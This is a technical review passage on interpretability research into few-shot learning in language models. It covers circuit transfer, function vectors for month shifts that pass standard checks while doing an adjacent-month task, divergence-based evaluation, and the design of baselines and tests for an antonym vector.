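None of these three studies extracted circuits from ordinary few-shot prompts. They mostly used short templated tasks, and many of the prompts state everything the model needs in one or two sentences. Makou and colleagues measured accuracy after adding two examples of the copying task, but they did not extract circuits from these longer prompts because preliminary timing suggested that finding each circuit would take roughly twice as long.

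The copying and sequence-completion tasks are the most similar to few-shot prompting, because they involve induction heads, which also help a model keep to the demonstrated labels. Circuits for these tasks transferred well between word frequencies and between sequence lengths. This is a modest reason to expect the label-copying part of few-shot behaviour to work similarly with different vocabulary. It is not evidence about how a model gets from "clean" to "dirty", because "dirty" is not in the prompt to copy.

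The studies suggest that a circuit found with one few-shot template may not explain the model's behaviour on another, and that two circuits with little overlap may still do the same job. The studies do not show how often either happens in few-shot prompts, or whether the nearly perpendicular function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice antonyms come from separate circuits.

A direct test would be to find several antonym circuits in each template, using prompts with shuffled labels as the corrupted prompts, and run every circuit on every template. The test would also need synonym prompts in the same templates. If an antonym circuit from the arrow template worked equally well on antonyms in the "Q:" and "A:" template and on synonyms in the arrow template, the transfer would show only that the model has a general mechanism for few-shot prompts, not one specific to antonyms.

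## Checking which task an internal signal carries

A function vector, like a circuit, may do something other than the task researchers name it after. The forum post on month shifts describes an example in detail. Its vectors passed three common checks but still made the model do a different task.

### Twelve vectors for shifting months

The experiment had 12 tasks, one for each shift from 0 to 11 months. After demonstrations of a three-month shift, for example, the right answer to "November" is "February". The prompts used the labels "Q:" and "A:". Working with Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to build a function vector for each shift, then injected it into prompts without demonstrations.

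They repeated the procedure with six sets of months: all 12, a set of nine, the two halves of the year, January to April, and September to December. The smaller sets were a control in a study of whether the 12 vectors form a circle, like the hours on a clock. The vectors did not form a circle. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts from smaller sets repeated months more often.

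The vectors from all six sets passed three checks:

1. The model could do the task from demonstrations. Its accuracy on every shift was well above 0.08, its average without demonstrations.
2. The vectors were stable. The researchers built each one twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine of at least 0.98.
3. The vectors affected the answers. Even in the worst set, they raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26 and made the right answer 3.3 times as likely.

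The researchers found the problem when they read the answers. With vectors from the September–December prompts, 95% of the answers were the month just before or after the query. For "February", the vector for a shift of three should have produced "May", but it typically produced "January" or "March".

### Counting the rival answer

To measure this, the researchers subtracted the share of adjacent-month answers from the share of intended answers:

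```
margin = share of intended answers − share of adjacent-month answers
```

A margin of +1 means the model always makes the intended shift, and −1 means it always gives an adjacent month. The average margin covers shifts of 2 to 10. It excludes shifts of 1 and 11 because their intended answer is itself an adjacent month, so those queries cannot distinguish the two rules. It also excludes a shift of 0, whose intended answer is only one month from both neighbours.

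| Months in the set | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the weakest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The first two checks favoured the wrong vectors. Requiring a few-shot accuracy of at least 0.5 on every shift would have rejected the two sets whose vectors mostly worked and kept the four whose vectors failed. Stability was also slightly higher for the smaller sets (0.991 to 0.993) than for the full set (0.980).

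With the full set's vectors, only 35% to 67.5% of the answers were right, because the margin was +0.35 and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. A margin near zero is even less informative, because the model could be giving both answers equally often or giving neither. It is better to report both shares as well as the margin.

### How the wrong vectors tripled accuracy

Without a vector or demonstrations, the model repeated the month in the query. This is correct only for a shift of 0, so average accuracy over the 12 shifts was 1/12, or 0.083. With the September–December vectors, the model never gave an answer 2 to 8 months ahead of the query, so it got nothing right on those seven shifts. If it was always right on shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and always wrong on the rest, its average would be 3/12, or 0.25. That is close to the reported 0.26, and an occasional right answer on shifts of 9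 or 10 could explain the difference.

However, choosing a neighbouring month at random would not produce 0.25:

| Rule | Shift 0 | Shift 1 | Shift 11 | Other shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat the query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| give either neighbour at random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 |
| move one month in the shorter direction, or stay put for shift 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

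A random neighbour would give no improvement over the baseline. To reach 0.26, the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 must have worked almost exactly as intended. The post reports only the average, so accuracy on each of these shifts would be a useful check.

The post describes the wrong task as a blend of "previous month" and "next month", because the adjacent-month answers were split almost evenly between the two. The split would also be even if the vectors for small shifts gave the next month and those for large shifts gave the previous one. In that case, the vectors would have kept the direction of the shift and lost only its size. Counting next-month and previous-month answers separately for each shift would show whether this happened.

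Averaging over the shifts hid the failure. For each task, Nadaf counts a vector as working if its mean accuracy across templates is above 0.10. The September–December vectors for shifts of 2 to 8 would fail if he treated each shift as a separate task, but the whole set would pass with a mean accuracy of 0.26 if he treated month-shifting as a single task.

### Why the model did better than its vectors

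With demonstrations in the prompt, the model could apply the shift to months that were not among the demonstrated inputs, and its accuracy did not drop. So it had worked out the size of the shift, even from prompts with only three different months.

This suggests that the extraction is at fault. The model may use information that the chosen heads don't carry or that averaging over prompts loses. Poor settings are a less likely explanation, since the researchers tried 672 combinations of layer, strength and vector on the failing sets and never got a positive margin. Unfamiliar queries don't explain the failure either. When the queries came only from September to December, the margin for that set was exactly −1.

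The post suggests that three different inputs don't fully determine the task, so a familiar neighbouring task replaces it. This is hard to reconcile with the few-shot results, because a single demonstration such as "September → December" rules out an adjacent-month rule, and the model gave the intended answers after these demonstrations.

It is also too early to say that the number of different months is the cause, because all four failing sets are short runs of consecutive months. A set such as January, April, July and October would keep the number of months low without making them consecutive. The particular months seem to matter too, because the margins of the two four-month sets differ by 0.24.

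The forum post covers only one model, and months may be an unusually hard case, because they have a fixed order and "next month" is a very familiar relation. Only one extraction method worked, since vectors made by Hendel and colleagues' method had a negative margin for every set, including all 12 months. The post therefore does not show how often the three checks miss a wrong vector.

One way to look for such a mismatch is to compare the vector's answers with the model's own few-shot answers. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

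```
divergence = Σ P_few-shot(answer) × log( P_few-shot(answer) / P_vector(answer) )
```

They average it over queries. Here is how it would treat two invented vectors for a shift of three, on the query "February":

| | "May" | "March" | Other months | Divergence from few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Working vector | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Adjacent-month vector | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.07 |

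Kwon and colleagues tested four extraction methods on four classification datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. The measure doesn't require an answer key or a guess about the rival task, so it could have flagged the month vectors before anyone read the answers they produced. But it uses the few-shot answers as the standard, so if the model judges reviews by their exclamation marks, a vector that reproduces this behaviour will score well.

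### How demonstrations add up to a vector

Why would repeated months change a vector at all? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, provide part of a possible answer by measuring what each demonstration contributes. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied state-space models.) They tested six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on ten tasks, in three steps:

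1. Run a few-shot prompt and add up the outputs of the function vector heads at the last token. This gives the vector v for the whole prompt.
2. Run the prompt again for each demonstration, and block attention so that the last token can draw only on that demonstration and the query. This gives a separate vector for each demonstration, v₁ to vₙ.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce v as a sum, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts:

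```
v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ
```

In Gemma 2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. When Wang and colleagues injected the sum into prompts without demonstrations, it recovered most of the real vector's effect. They also tested 20 demonstrations on two tasks and two models, where the cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97 and the sum gave 82% to 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

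The attention mechanism does not guarantee this result. Each head takes a weighted average, but its weights depend on the whole prompt, so a fixed set of weights could have failed when the demonstrations changed.

Some demonstrations count for more than others. In one task, the model has to put verbs into the past tense. The pair "let → let" fits both this task and plain copying, whereas "make → made" fits only the past tense. These are the weights in Gemma 2 2B for prompts with five demonstrations, of which the second and fourth were unambiguous:

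| Demonstration | 1 | 2 (clear) | 3 | 4 (clear) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations isolated from one another | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Demonstrations can draw on earlier ones | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The clear demonstrations had 46% of the total weight when the demonstrations were isolated, and 77% when later ones could draw on earlier ones. Attention changed similarly in prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear. The clear ones received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when the demonstrations were isolated, and 61% when they could interact. Equal attention to each demonstration would have given the clear ones 30%, so in this case the preference for them came almost entirely from the interaction between demonstrations.

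The interaction could improve a vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the information they copy. Wang and colleagues also tested these two effects separately, across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt arrangement. The change in attention improved injection accuracy by at least 5 points in 146 combinations, and the change in copied information did so in 56.

Their measure of quality is accuracy after injection, which has the same weakness seen with the month vectors. A vector for copying would get credit on any test verb that the task leaves unchanged, like "let". A margin based on verbs that change, like "make", would avoid this.

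If the month vectors also add up this way, each demonstration would contribute something about the shift and something about its particular month. Averaging across prompts would partly cancel the month-specific parts if the demonstrations used many different months, but those parts would remain if the same three or four months kept recurring.

The same reasoning could explain why the smaller sets looked more stable. Both halves of the stability check used prompts with the same few months, so both versions of a vector would contain the same month-specific parts. Building one version from September and October and the other from November and December would be a harder test. But adding up demonstrations does not explain why the model then answers with an adjacent month. Giving clear demonstrations more weight doesn't explain it either, since every demonstration of a shift of three rules out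 the adjacent-month rule.

### Choosing a baseline

A vector's effect also needs a baseline, and a random vector of the same length may not be enough. Suppose the vector for a shift of three makes the model answer "May" to "February" 10% of the time, and the random vector never does. If the vectors for the other shifts also produce "May" 10% of the time, the first vector may only be making the model name a month.

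Shuffling the labels of real vectors provides this comparison. The month study did this with its 12 vectors, so that the vector for a shift of seven might be labelled as a shift of three. The mislabelled vectors still have realistic lengths and share whatever is common to all month prompts. This matters because one shared component made up 80% to 95% of the month vectors.

The researchers set two pass marks for each test, one from shuffled vectors and one from random data. The random-data mark was about 150 times lower than the shuffled-vector mark in two cases and 100 times higher in another. In the rest, the two were roughly equal. A baseline of random data can therefore make a test much too easy or much too hard.

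Wang and colleagues' results show the same problem. Their reconstruction reached a cosine similarity of 0.925. This fell to almost zero when they scrambled the numbers within each demonstration's vector, but was often still 0.80 to 0.85 when they used intact vectors from the wrong prompts for the same task. Most of the similarity therefore comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and only about 0.1 depends on the particular demonstrations.

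In the preprint *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) used both random vectors and vectors for the wrong operation. The tasks included finding the next or previous item in a cycle of 16, such as the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. The prompts described the task in words, without demonstrations.

In one test, Shan took Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden state for "the number before 3", subtracted its hidden state for "the number after 3", and added the difference to a prompt asking for the letter after i. If the difference carries the change of operation, the model should move from "j" towards "h". Because 3 and i are at different places in their cycles, the difference can't work just by carrying over the position of the answer. The score was:

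```
score = log P("h") − log P("j")
```

The increase in this score had to exceed both the average increase from 32 random vectors of the same length and the increase from a vector for a different change of operation. Shan tested 36 combinations of wording, cycles and operations in two stages, and only one passed both. That combination used the numbers and letters, with a prompt that spelled out the whole procedure.

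In the second stage, Shan measured the effect of the vectors in only six of the combinations, because the model did not do the basic tasks well enough in the other 30. Those 30 are therefore not evidence against transfer. The score can also rise because "j" becomes less likely, even if the model never answers "h".

### A test for the antonym vector

The same approach would work for an antonym vector:

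1. **Choose the rival task.** Inject the vector, read some of the answers, and look for a pattern among the wrong ones. Word association is a likely rival for antonyms. If the task has several parts, doing only one of them is another, because Li and colleagues found that function vectors had a limited scope in tasks that combine unrelated subtasks.
2. **Score only conflict items.** Use queries such as "high", for which the two rules give different answers. Count both kinds of answer, and everything else separately.
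3. **Vary the diversity of the demonstrations.** Build one vector from prompts that use many different word pairs and another from prompts that repeat a few, with the same number of demonstrations in each.
4. **Use other real vectors as the baseline.** Inject vectors for synonyms and translation into the same prompts at the same layer and strength, and include a run with no vector.
5. **Run the few-shot prompts on the same queries.** This shows whether a failure comes from the model or from the extraction.

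With invented numbers for 100 conflict items, the results might be:

| Added to the prompt | Antonyms | Associated words | Other answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 40 | 58 | −0.38 |
| synonym vector | 5 | 35 | 60 | −0.30 |
| antonym vector, three different pairs | 12 | 60 | 28 | −0.48 |
| antonym vector, ten different pairs | 60 | 10 | 30 | +0.50 |
| few-shot demonstrations, three different pairs | 75 | 5 | 20 | +0.70 |

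Adding the vector from three pairs produces six times as many antonyms as adding no vector, so it would pass an ordinary check of causal effect. But the number of associated words rises much more, from 40 to 60. Few-shot prompts with the same three pairs produce 75 antonyms, so the model can infer the relation from those pairs and the vector does not capture it.

The vector from ten pairs clearly does better than the synonym vector, so its effect is unlikely to come from a general push towards single-word answers. The vector could still encode a rule that gives the same answers as antonymy on these 100 words, such as naming the other end of a scale. That rule would give "low" for "high" but has no obvious answer for "buy", whose opposite is "sell", so verbs like this would be the next items to try.
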